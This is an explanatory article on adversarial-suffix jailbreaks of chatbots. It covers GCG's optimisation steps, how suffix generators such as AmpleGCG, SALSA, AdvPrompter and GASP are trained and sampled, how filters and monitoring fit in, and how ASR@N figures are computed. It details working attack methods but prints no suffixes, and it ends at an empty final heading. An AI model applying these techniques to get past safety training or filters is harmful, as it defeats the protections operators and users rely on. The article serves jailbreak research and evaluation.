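# Reliability of few-attempt jailbreak attacks across general-purpose and specialised chatbots

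## Adversarial suffixes, chatbot deployments and attack success rates

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its safety training should have made it refuse. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-plays written by hand. Others leave the harmful request unchanged and add a string after it, called an adversarial suffix, which may be readable text but is often a meaningless mix of word fragments, code and punctuation. Researchers first found these suffixes by slow computer search. Since 2024 they have also trained suffix generators, models that learn from successful suffixes and write new ones in seconds. Researchers report that these generators can overcome the refusals of several well-known models in a modest number of tries per request. How far those results apply to a given chatbot depends on how the researchers defined a try and a success, and on what kind of system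 they attacked.

### Why a chatbot refuses

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, most of it scraped from the internet. That text contains a good deal of harmful material, so the raw model can produce harmful material too. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which developers then fine-tune the model on example answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. After this training, the model is most likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal.

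Chatbots usually refuse harmful requests that are made plainly. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) sent 388 such requests to commercial models. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while two Claude models and Google's PaLM-2 complied with none.

But the training changes which answer is likely mainly for the kinds of input that the developers thought to include. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the success of gibberish suffixes to developers collecting bad answers to natural-language requests and paying little attention to strings that no user would write. More data of the same kind may not fix this, since such strings almost never appear in ordinary use.

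### The GCG search

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that Judge(LLM(P), G) is true, where LLM(P) is the model's response, G is the harmful goal, and the judge is the rule, classifier or person that decides whether the response fulfils the goal. A yes-or-no verdict gives a search little guidance, because nearly every random string fails and the verdict is the same for each failure. The attacker therefore needs a quantity that measures how close each failed attempt came to succeeding.

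Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, supplies one. Let x be the request, s the suffix, and y an affirmative target answer, that is, an opening in which the model agrees and repeats what it has been asked for. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

L(s) = −log p(y | x followed by s),

where p is the probability that the model, having read the request and the suffix, produces y. A model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product over the tokens of y, and the loss is a sum of one term per token. If the model gives the affirmative opening a chance of one in a thousand, L is about 6.9 (with natural logarithms); if a better suffix raises the chance to one half, L falls to about 0.7.

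The target is only the opening of a response, for two reasons. A harmful request has many possible answers, so demanding one particular text would tie the search to wording the model might never produce. A model that begins by agreeing also tends to continue that way. Zou and colleagues have the opening repeat the request because a suffix optimised only for an affirmative first word could produce it by changing the subject.

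The search begins with a placeholder suffix and improves it by swapping tokens:

1. For each position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token there. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change if that token took the place.
2. Keep the most promising replacements at every position and draw a random batch of single swaps from them.
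3. Run the model on each candidate to get its exact loss, since the gradient is only a linear approximation.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

Step 1 requires the model's weights, because the attacker has to work backwards through every layer of the network to obtain the gradient, and a chat window returns only text. The attacker therefore runs the search on a model whose weights they hold. The search can also cover several requests and several models together by adding up their losses. It then produces a universal suffix, which is meant to work on requests outside the search.

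A success rate for GCG means little without the target model, the date, the requests and the judge. On open models from 2023, Zou and colleagues succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat when they optimised a separate suffix for each request. A single universal suffix, optimised on 25 requests, worked on 98% and 84% of 100 new requests, respectively. A year later, Chao and colleagues ran GCG on other requests with a stricter judge and measured 80% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but they ran a shorter search than the original to save computation, which may partly explain the low figure.

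### What the attacker can see

Security researchers classify attacks partly by what the attacker knows and can do, as in the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. For jailbreaks, they usually classify by the attacker's access to the target. *One Leak Away* (2025), which deals with attacks on fine-tuned models, distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can send queries and read the answers. A no-box attacker gets no feedback from the target, not even a refusal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) adds a gray-box level, at which the attacker sees the model's token probabilities but has neither parameters nor gradients.

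These levels describe an attacker's relation to a particular target, so the same method can have different levels for different targets. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* lists the first suffix generator, AmpleGCG, as a white-box attack, which fits the source model, where its makers found their training suffixes. When they try the generator's output on GPT-4, whose weights they do not have, GPT-4 is the target model and the attack is a transfer, so the suffix has to work on a model it was not optimised for. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of jailbreak robustness, allows for this in its definitions by letting a black-box attacker use surrogate models, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) puts GCG among the "white-box transferable attacks" for the same reason.

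Feedback also matters when an attacker has more than one attempt. With black-box access, an attacker can send suffixes one after another, read each answer and stop at the first useful one. An attacker who never sees the answers can't tell which attempt succeeded, so the single-attempt success rate is more relevant to them.

### A model and a deployment

Most of the suffix literature attacks models, while people use deployments. A deployment is the whole system behind the chat window, and a suffix has several layers to get through:

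- an input filter, usually a classifier that checks the user's message and can block it before the model receives it;
- the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the software places around the user's text along with formatting that marks who is speaking;
- the model itself, with its safety training;
- an output filter that checks the answer before the user gets it;
- monitoring, through which the operator can notice a run of suspicious requests and act on the account.

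Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, place one filter before the language model and another after it. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the first filter, the answer passes the second, and a judge finds the answer harmful. They tested ten attacks on 417 requests and found that nearly all the attacks could be detected by at least one filter. The ten included AdvPrompter, which generates readable suffixes, but not GCG. Meta's classifier Llama Guard flagged 95% of AdvPrompter's prompts for Llama-2-7B at the input, and 4% got past both its input and output checks.

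"At least one filter" is a generous standard, since an operator runs a particular filter, which may not be the best of several. In the same tests, an attack on Llama-3.1-8B that disguises requests as programming tasks got past OpenAI's moderation service in 76% of cases but never got past another classifier, PromptGuard. Chao and colleagues report that a filter that blocks improbable text cut the success rate of GCG's gibberish on Vicuna from 80% to 3%. They did not adapt the attack to the filter, so an attacker who knew of the filter might do better.

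An attacker also learns less from each failure when attacking a whole deployment. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that the attacker sees the final outcome but not the filter's internal workings. A bare refusal may not reveal which layer produced it.

Suppose that a software company runs a general-purpose assistant on its own large model, with filters for common misuse such as fraud and malware. A charity runs an emotional-support chatbot on a small open-weight model that it has fine-tuned on counselling conversations. Its system prompt keeps the chatbot to that subject, and a filter looks for signs of suicide risk. Someone asks both chatbots for a fraudulent e-mail and appends the same suffix, found by running GCG on the public model that the charity started from. The suffix was not optimised on the company's model, and the company's filter is built to catch such requests.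 The charity's model is closely related to the one the suffix was optimised on, though fine-tuning has changed the weights in ways that might help or hurt the attack. The charity's filter was not designed to catch fraud, but its system prompt puts e-mails of any kind off topic. Because the two systems differ in both their models and their safeguards, a success rate measured on one is not a good estimate for the other.

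### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge decides that the attack succeeded. When the attacker gets several tries, researchers generally report ASR@N, the share of requests for which at least one of N tries succeeds. Rajput and Subramanyam use this measure, sampling N suffixes for each request and counting a success if any of them elicits a harmful response.

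ASR@N counts a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of N suffixes produces a harmful response, so it can be much higher than the share of responses that are harmful. For example, if 100 requests are each tried with 100 suffixes and exactly one response per request is harmful, ASR@100 is 100%, although 99% of the 10,000 responses are harmless. Zou and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023 with a much smaller N. Their best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, and allowing up to four suffixes per request raised the rate to 46.9%.

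Three sets of harmful requests recur in this literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for their GCG paper, has 500 instructions by their count, but 520 according to *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) and later users. MaliciousInstruct has 100 requests, ten in each of ten categories, and leans more towards manipulation and financial fraud. JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, also has 100, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic so that researchers can check whether a model or a defence refuses too much. Because older sets contained duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil, Chao and colleagues wanted every request to be distinct and answerable in text. They wrote 55 of the 100 and took 18 from AdvBench, so the two sets overlap. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) still uses JailbreakBench's 100 requests to test recent open models such as Gemma-4-31B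 and Qwen3.8-27B.

Researchers often test attacks on only part of a benchmark. Liao and Sun used 100 AdvBench requests, and deliberately chose 56 of them from those on which an extended GCG search had failed against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Kumar and colleagues cut the number to 50 for their tests on OpenAI's models, to save money. Their 18% attack success rate on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o therefore represents nine successful requests.

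### What counts as few attempts

Kumar and colleagues promise higher success "in fewer attempts" in their title, and their experiments allow 100, 200 or 400 suffixes per request. Liao and Sun mostly sample around 200, and Rajput and Subramanyam sample 100. These numbers are small only in comparison with GCG, for which Chao and colleagues count about 256,000 queries per request.

The two numbers count somewhat different things, though. GCG's queries run on the attacker's own copy of a model, where nobody else sees them, while a generator's 100 or 200 tries go to the target, so the operator of a commercial chatbot would receive every one. The smaller number also leaves out the long search that first found the suffixes the generator learns from. Chao and colleagues point out a similar omission for another attack in their benchmark, which combines a hand-made prompt with random search. It needs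 only 25 queries on average against Llama-2, but that count excludes the effort of preparing the prompt and its starting suffix.

Attacks succeed much less often when they are limited to one try per request. Rajput and Subramanyam's generator jailbroke Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model, on 96% of requests with 100 tries at each, but on 5% with a single try.

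## How suffix generators are trained and sampled

Training a suffix generator requires many suffixes that have already worked. The original GCG supplies very few because it keeps only the lowest-loss candidate for each request. Liao and Sun checked the discarded candidates and found that thousands of them worked, sometimes on requests where the chosen suffix had failed. They trained AmpleGCG on these successful suffixes.

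### Why the lowest loss can mislead

Liao and Sun plotted the loss of the candidate suffixes that GCG tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat for one harmful request, and marked the ones that jailbroke the model. Suffixes with a lower loss succeeded more often. But some with a very low loss failed, and GCG repeatedly passed over successful suffixes with a higher loss.

GCG computes the loss for each token of the affirmative opening as if the model had already written all the earlier ones. In a real attack, the model has to write the first token itself. If that token begins a refusal, the model tends to go on refusing, however likely the rest of the opening would have been after an affirmative first token.

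Suppose the opening has 20 tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 1% and each later token 99%, so the loss is about 4.8. With suffix B, it gives the first token 60% and each later token 75%, so the loss is about 6.0. GCG selects A because its loss is lower, even though the model then almost always starts with something else, probably an apology. With B, the model starts by agreeing more often than not.

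Liao and Sun examined low-loss suffixes that had failed. At each position, they ranked the model's possible tokens by probability and noted the target token's rank. It was at or near the top at every position except the first, where a token that begins a refusal was more probable.

Liao and Sun tried to fix this by giving the first tokens more weight in the loss, but some failures remained. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, had more success with a weighting that shifts during the search towards the target tokens to which the model currently gives the lowest probability. They also added a penalty for a word that occurs in most refusals. On 200 AdvBench requests, their search jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat in 99.5% of cases, against 66% for GCG in their own rerun, and took 41 iterations on average instead of 534. They also built their target openings differently from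 the original GCG paper, so the new weighting may not account for the whole gain. Their method still has to run a new search for each new suffix.

*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) scores a suffix by the usual loss, averaged over a set of training requests, but proposes a broader search.

Liao and Sun's solution was to keep every candidate suffix GCG produced and try them all. On 30 random AdvBench requests, the single suffix GCG chose jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat 20% of the time, while trying the full set succeeded 77% of the time. On Vicuna-7B, which has weaker safety training, the rate rose from 93% to 100%. For each request that succeeded on Llama-2, they found about 12,300 different suffixes that worked.

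The rise from 20% to 77% comes from many more tries as well as a better choice of suffix. GCG's 20% is based on one suffix per request. Liao and Sun report about 192,000 candidates when every suffix is kept, in a later run on the same model. If the count was similar here, roughly 6% of the candidates worked on the requests that could be broken at all, or about 5% over all 30 requests. An attacker with a single try would therefore do better with the lowest-loss suffix, at 20%, than with a random candidate. The loss is a poor guide mainly for someone who wants many working suffixes, such as a researcher collecting training data.

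### From search to generator

Trying 192,000 suffixes on every new request is impractical, so Liao and Sun used the successful ones to train a model that writes suffixes directly. They worked in five stages:

1. **Overgenerate.** They ran GCG separately on each of 445 AdvBench requests and saved every candidate.
2. **Filter.** They sent the candidates to the target model and kept those whose responses two judges both counted as harmful. One judge looks for stock refusal phrases. The other, Beaver-Cost, is a model that rates how harmful a response is. For 318 requests, they found working suffixes on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, and they trained on these requests only.
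3. **Balance.** Candidates from the same step of the search differ by a single token, so a random selection would contain many near-copies. Liao and Sun sorted the successful suffixes into bands by their loss and drew up to 200 per request from across the bands. This left about 58,000 pairs of request and suffix for Llama-2.
4. **Train.** They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on these pairs, so that it reads a request and writes a suffix for it.
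5. **Sample.** For a new request, the generator writes many different suffixes, and the attacker tries them on the target.

A suffix generator assigns a probability to every possible suffix, and the simplest way to sample from it is to draw at random according to those probabilities. But a few suffixes are far more probable than the rest, so random draws keep returning the same ones. In Liao and Sun's test, 1,000 draws gave only 208 different suffixes, and the success rate on Llama-2 rose no higher than 94%.

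Beam search builds several strings at once and keeps the most probable ones as they grow. This avoids exact repeats, but the strings often resemble each other. Liao and Sun settled on group beam search, which divides the strings into groups and penalises each group for writing what another has already written. With 200 suffixes per request, group beam search broke 99% of requests, compared with 94% for ordinary beam search. It did so even though it found only 11 working suffixes per broken request, while ordinary beam search found about 32. Some requests can apparently be broken only by suffixes to which the generator assigns low probability, and ordinary beam search misses these. More varied suffixes can therefore raise ASR@N even when fewer of them work, because the measure needs just one success per request.

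### What AmpleGCG achieved and what it cost

The main test targeted Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 AdvBench requests that were not in the training data. The times are for producing suffixes for all 100 requests.

| Method | Suffixes per request | ASR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search for each request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| The same, keeping all candidates | about 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
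| GCG, one search for universal suffixes | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| The same, keeping the best of each step | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 100 | 93% | 3 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

The first two rows understate GCG's performance, because the separate search had already failed on 56 of the 100 requests and so could succeed on 44 at most. The universal suffixes are a better comparison. With 257 suffixes each, the universal set broke 94% of the requests and AmpleGCG broke 99%.

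AmpleGCG broke 96% of the 56 hard requests with 100 suffixes, while the 257 universal suffixes, which are the same for every request, broke 80%. Most of these requests were therefore hard only for a search that started afresh on each one. Liao and Sun conclude from AmpleGCG's result that it had learned which suffixes suit which requests. Such learning may explain the gap between the two rates, but AmpleGCG's suffixes were also more varied, which could have helped too.

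On MaliciousInstruct, AmpleGCG reached 90% with 100 suffixes and 99% with 200, compared with 80% for the universal set. None of the suffixes AmpleGCG generated for the AdvBench requests were among GCG's candidates for those requests, so it was producing new strings.

The generator takes six minutes for 100 requests, or about four seconds each, while a separate GCG search takes more than an hour per request. That excludes the search that produced the training data, which ran for more than 500 hours if the 445 training requests took as long per request as the test requests did. An attacker who wants to break one request therefore saves no time by training a generator. It saves time only over many requests, or for someone who gets the generator from its makers.

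When AmpleGCG generated 200 suffixes per request, an average of 11 (5.5%) succeeded on each request it broke. GCG's own candidates had a similar success rate of 6% on the requests they could break, although the two sets of requests differ. AmpleGCG's individual suffixes therefore don't seem to have been much more reliable than those it learned from. Its advantages were that it wrote suffixes faster and covered more requests.

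### What AmpleGCG-Plus changed

Kumar and colleagues varied three choices that Liao and Sun had left untested, and measured how often each generator jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on a given request within 100 tries. Liao and Sun had started from a model pretrained on ordinary language, although the suffixes look nothing like it. They had discarded most of the successful suffixes. They had also filtered responses with Beaver-Cost, which sometimes passed responses that neither refused the request nor contained harmful content.

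| Starting model | Training suffixes | Filter | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Up to 200 per request | Beaver-Cost | 78% |
| Untrained | All successful ones | Beaver-Cost | 74% |
| Pretrained | Up to 200 per request | Beaver-Cost | 93% |
| Pretrained | All successful ones | Beaver-Cost | 96% |
| Pretrained | All successful ones | HarmBench classifier | 99% |

The choice of starting model made the largest difference. A generator pretrained on ordinary text did 15 to 22 percentage points better than one with the same architecture and random initial weights, even though the suffixes are gibberish. Kumar and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps the generator group similar requests and match each group with a type of suffix, but they did not test this. A pretrained model may also learn faster from a limited set of examples, whatever the examples look like.

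The other differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Kumar and colleagues describe a test set of 50 requests, on which 78% and 74% differ by two requests. Each request is worth two percentage points, so 93% and 99% cannot come from a set of 50, and the table may combine results from different sets. With more data, the pretrained generator did slightly better and the untrained one slightly worse, but both changes could be chance.

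The case for the stricter filter is stronger than the three-point gain suggests. The success rate rose even though the HarmBench classifier, a model built to judge jailbreaks, removed almost 1.6 million pairs from the training set. Beaver-Cost, the looser filter, was also the judge in this test, so the generator trained on the more strictly filtered data did slightly better even by the looser filter's standard.

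Kumar and colleagues chose the generator in the last row as AmpleGCG-Plus and compared it with AmpleGCG on the 100 AdvBench requests from the earlier paper. The two performed almost equally when judged by Beaver-Cost alone. With 100 suffixes, AmpleGCG scored 93% and AmpleGCG-Plus 96%, and both scored 99% with 200. The gap was wider when they counted only responses that the HarmBench classifier also judged harmful. AmpleGCG then scored 81%, 90% and 93% with 100, 200 and 400 suffixes, and AmpleGCG-Plus scored 90%, 95% and 97%.

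On this target, "fewer attempts" in the paper's title means that AmpleGCG-Plus needed 100 tries to do what AmpleGCG did with 200. The improvement was greater on MaliciousInstruct, from 79% to 96% with 100 tries under both judges. Some of it may come from the choice of judge, though, because the HarmBench classifier was used both to select the training data for AmpleGCG-Plus and to help score the test. A generator trained on examples that one classifier accepts may get better at passing that classifier in particular.

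### SALSA, a generator that ignores the request

If a fixed set of 257 suffixes works on most requests, a generator may not need the request as input. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, give further reason to think so. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, optimising each one for a single request. They then tried every suffix on 741 requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on at least 2% of the requests, or about 15 of them, but their strength varied widely.

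Rajput and Subramanyam took the suffixes for SALSA from the data that Ben-Tov and colleagues released. After removing duplicates and the placeholder strings from which each search starts, they had 1,686 suffixes, far fewer than AmpleGCG's 58,000 pairs. Of these, 1,274 came from searches on Gemma-2, 299 from Qwen2.5 and 113 from Llama-3.1. Rajput and Subramanyam included suffixes from the middle of a search as well as finished ones because they wanted to cover the whole region in which working suffixes lie, not only the points where GCG stops.

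SALSA is a variational autoencoder, a type of model with two halves. The encoder turns a suffix s into a probability distribution over vectors z, which serve as a compressed description of the suffix. The decoder takes such a vector and writes a suffix from it, token by token. Training maximises

E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the original suffix from its vector. In the second term, the KL divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution, q(z | s), is from the standard normal distribution, N(0, I). The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. Because the second term keeps the vectors close to a known distribution, the attacker can generate a new suffix after training without the encoder, by drawing a random vector from that distribution and decoding it.

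AmpleGCG learns a distribution over suffixes for each request. SALSA learns a single distribution for all requests, so its suffixes don't depend on the request.

Rajput and Subramanyam offer a short mathematical argument for why this could work. Fix a target model and a population of harmful requests. Let J(s) be the probability that suffix s jailbreaks the model on a random request, and let Succ(p) be the average of J(s) when one draws s from a distribution p. Write p_A for the distribution that picks at random from the 1,686 training suffixes and p_θ for the generator's distribution. Then

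|Succ(p_θ) − Succ(p_A)| ≤ TV(p_θ, p_A).

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible suffixes, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no suffix in common. The inequality holds because J(s) lies between 0 and 1, so moving some probability from one set of suffixes to another cannot change the average of J by more than the amount moved. If the training suffixes work 30% of the time on average and the distance is 0.1, the generator's suffixes work between 20% and 40% of the time on average.

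The bound compares the generator with its training suffixes only on the same target. For a new target, J is a different function, and the training suffixes may rarely work. In that case, a generator that matched them perfectly would rarely work either. The bound does not show whether suffixes transfer to a new model, which depends on the models themselves.

The bound also concerns the average success of a single suffix, while researchers usually report ASR@N. It treats two generators alike if their suffixes each work 3% of the time. But if the first generator's suffixes succeed independently of each other on each request, 100 tries will break about 95% of requests, while if the second's all work on the same 3% of requests, 100 tries will break only 3%.

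Total variation also ignores how similar two strings are. Because p_A gives all its probability to 1,686 suffixes, the distance is at least 0.9 if 90% of the generator's output is new, however closely the new suffixes resemble the old ones. The bound then permits almost any success rate. It is informative only for a generator that mostly repeats its training data, which would defeat the purpose of generating new suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam present the argument as an intuition, and the evidence for SALSA has to come from experiments.

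The most direct experiment compares SALSA with its own training data. For each of 100 requests, Rajput and Subramanyam drew 100 suffixes at random from the 1,686 and tried them on GPT-4o. At least one worked for 32% of the requests, compared with 45% for 100 suffixes from the generator. They infer that SALSA produces effective suffixes outside its training set, since a model that had only memorised the set would not be expected to beat it. The result supports this inference, but with 100 requests per condition, a standard two-sample test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the 13-point difference. The 32% success rate also means that much of the attack's strength came from the training suffixes alone.

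SALSA did about as well as AmpleGCG-Plus on open models. With 100 suffixes per request, it broke every AdvBench request on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, both open models from 2023. On Llama-2-13b-chat, it broke 96% in the main test and averaged 98.6% over five repeat runs. AmpleGCG-Plus scored 100% on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B and 99% on Llama-2-13b-chat, but it had trained on suffixes from Llama-2-13b-chat, while SALSA had seen no suffixes from any of the three targets. A generator that does not see the request can therefore match one that does, at least with 100 tries on models this easy to break. Because nearly every request broke, the test cannot show whether fitting the suffix to the request would have taken fewer tries.

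SALSA is also much smaller than the other generators. It uses a two-layer recurrent network, while AmpleGCG-Plus uses a language model with seven billion parameters. SALSA writes 100 suffixes in 0.041 seconds, compared with 3.46 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus. The 85-fold speed-up that Rajput and Subramanyam stress matters little to the attack as a whole, because sending 100 prompts to the target and waiting for the answers takes far longer than three seconds on most systems. The smaller model does reduce the hardware needed to run the generator.

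### Generators that find their own examples

AmpleGCG and SALSA both require running GCG first. Other generators look for their own training examples. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (2024) describes one of these, ADV-LLM, which starts as an ordinary pretrained model and improves in rounds. In each round, it generates candidate suffixes, measures how likely the target model is to answer affirmatively after each one, and trains on those that succeed. Early rounds use more random sampling so that the generator tries many kinds of suffix, and later rounds reduce the randomness as it learns what works. ADV-LLM uses the target's token probabilities instead of GCG's gradients, so training it requires only gray-box access to the target.

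Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, use a similar cycle to produce suffixes that a person could have written. A suffix of this kind continues the request in plain English and makes it sound more innocent. For a request x, a suffix q and an affirmative answer y, they minimise

−Σ (1/t) log p_target(y_t | x, q, y_1 … y_{t−1}) − λ log p_base(q | x).

The first part is GCG's loss with a weight of 1/t on the t-th token of the answer, so the first token counts ten times as much as the tenth. Paulus and colleagues chose these weights because the first tokens strongly influence the rest of the answer, as Liao and Sun also observed with failed suffixes. The second part measures readability and is small when an ordinary language model assigns the suffix a high probability as a continuation of the request. The constant λ sets the weight of readability relative to success.

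The generator could not be trained on this objective directly, because a suffix consists of separate tokens and gradients do not pass through the choice of one token over another. Training it with reinforcement learning did not produce an effective attack. Training therefore alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator proposes possible next tokens, and a search builds a good suffix from them by checking the options against the objective. In the second, the generator trains on the suffixes the search has found. As the generator improves, it proposes better tokens for the next search.

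Like ADV-LLM, AdvPrompter needs the target's token probabilities during training but no gradients. Once trained, it writes a suffix in one or two seconds, compared with 20 minutes to several hours for earlier search methods, according to Paulus and colleagues. They also argue that the suffix has to fit the request, because a universal suffix cannot match each request's grammar or topic. SALSA's results don't contradict this, because gibberish has no topic to match, while a readable suffix that ignored the request would often make no sense after it.

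Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, drop the need for token probabilities, so that someone with nothing more than text access to a chatbot can train the generator on it. They proceed in three stages:

1. A language model without safety training writes readable suffixes for several hundred harmful requests, and the generator learns to imitate them. These suffixes are generic and may fail on any particular target.
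2. For each of a further set of requests, the generator proposes a pool of suffixes. Basani and Zhang try some of them on the target, and a second language model scores the answers on 21 kinds of harm. From these scores, a statistical model estimates how well the untried suffixes would do and how uncertain each estimate is. It then selects the next suffix to try, favouring those with a high estimate or a high uncertainty. In this way only the more promising suffixes cost a query.
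3. The generator trains on the results and learns to prefer the suffix that did best for a request over those that did worse. Stages 2 and 3 then alternate.

Basani and Zhang search using Bayesian optimisation. They use a score with many grades instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so even a partial success helps the statistical model choose where to search next. When they removed the second and third stages, the remaining generator did much worse against Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, so imitation alone was not enough.

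GASP and AdvPrompter were each given up to ten tries at each of 100 new requests. On Mistral-7B their success rates were fairly close, at 84% for GASP and 71% for AdvPrompter according to StrongREJECT, an independent judge based on a language model. On Llama-2-7B, GASP's rate varied widely with the judge, from 0% by a search for refusal phrases to 31% by StrongREJECT and 64% by the 21-part score used to guide its training. AdvPrompter's rate stayed between 4% and 7% under all three. The 31% figure is the most reliable of GASP's three Llama-2-7B results, because the refusal-phrase search covers only wording and the 21-part score is biased towards GASP, which was trained on it.

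GASP's advantage over AdvPrompter also shrank on established benchmarks, even by GASP's own score. With ten tries on Llama-2-7B, GASP succeeded on 63% of AdvBench requests, compared with 51% for AdvPrompter. On HarmBench, another public collection, GASP succeeded on 38% and AdvPrompter on 39%. The large gap in the main test may therefore be partly due to the requests that Basani and Zhang assembled for it.

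It is hard to tell from these numbers whether readable or gibberish suffixes are the stronger attack, because AmpleGCG had 200 tries to reach its 99% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and GASP had ten. Liao and Sun report no AmpleGCG results for fewer than 50 tries. Basani and Zhang left AmpleGCG out of their evaluation of GASP because they regard it as a refinement of GCG.

Readability helps an attack mainly against people and filters that look for strange text. Basani and Zhang showed 20 prompts, five from each of four attacks, to 52 participants, most of them university students. About 79% found GASP's prompts the easiest to read, and 16% chose AdvPrompter's. Participants more often suspected an attack in prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, another search method. A generator can lose this advantage on a target that is hard to break. Kumar and colleagues found that AdvPrompter's suffixes could still look unnatural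 when they ran it against Llama-2-7B-Chat.

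## How attempts and judges determine the success rate

AmpleGCG broke 99% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 200 tries per request, and GASP broke 31% with ten. Comparing these figures requires knowing how quickly success accumulates over repeated tries and how many of the counted successes are real. An attack that works a few percent of the time can break nearly every request within a hundred tries. Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success.

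### Success over independent tries

Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other tries. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker needs only one success, so

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 5%, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries, a 90% chance in 45 and a 99% chance in 90. The same formula gives an operator's chance of noticing at least one of the tries.

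Rajput and Subramanyam measured SALSA's success on Llama-2-13b-chat with different numbers of tries at each of 100 requests. The third column below shows what the formula predicts for p = 5%, the single-try result. The last column shows the value of p, the success rate per try, that would produce each measured ASR.

| Tries per request | Measured ASR | Predicted with p = 5% | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|
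| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% | 4.3% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% | 5.1% |
| 35 | 80% | 83% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% | 3.6% |
| 75 | 92% | 98% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 3.2% |

The single-try success rate comes from only five successful requests, so it is a poor basis for prediction. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Across that range, the formula gives a success rate of 28% to 83% at 15 tries, and 89% to almost 100% at 100 tries.

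The results for larger numbers of tries are more informative. The implied p falls from about 5% at 25 tries to 3% at 100, which is weak evidence that some requests are harder than others. A constant p of 4% predicts success rates of 46%, 64%, 76%, 87%, 95% and 98% for 15 to 100 tries, and every measured value is within nine points of the prediction. When Rajput and Subramanyam repeated the 100-try test five times, the average was 98.6%, which implies a p of 4.2%. SALSA's results on this model are therefore close to what we would expect if all requests were equally difficult and tries were independent.

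Rajput and Subramanyam infer from the steep rise that SALSA's suffixes are individually weak and that success is spread over many of them. They argue that a generator that had settled on a few reliable suffixes would do well even with few tries. The 5% single-try rate supports the claim that individual suffixes are weak. It is less certain that success is spread over many suffixes, because the same suffix can produce different results on repeated tries. Many chatbots pick each token at random according to its probability, so they may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

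### When some requests are harder than others

If each request i has its own success probability p_i, the formula applies to each request separately, and ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over all requests. If p_i is 10% for half the requests and zero for the rest, the average success rate per try is still 5%, but ASR@100 is only 50%, and more tries cannot raise it above that.

For a given average success rate per try, ASR@N is lower when some requests are easier to break than others, provided N is greater than one. This is because ASR@N counts each request only once, so repeated successes on an easy request don't raise it. The average success rate per try therefore sets an upper limit on ASR@N but doesn't determine it.

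With ordinary beam search, about 32 of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes worked on each request it broke. At a 16% success rate, 200 independent tries would break essentially every request, but AmpleGCG failed on 6% of them. Some requests were probably harder than others, and similar suffixes tend to fail together. SALSA avoids the similarity by drawing each suffix independently, but some requests are still harder for it to break.

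A researcher who has already recorded many tries can calculate ASR@N for smaller N without assuming that the tries are independent. If k of M recorded tries at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N tries contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, trace this estimator to research on code generation. It cannot estimate ASR@N for N greater than M, which requires a model of how difficulty varies between requests.

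### Predicting success with more tries

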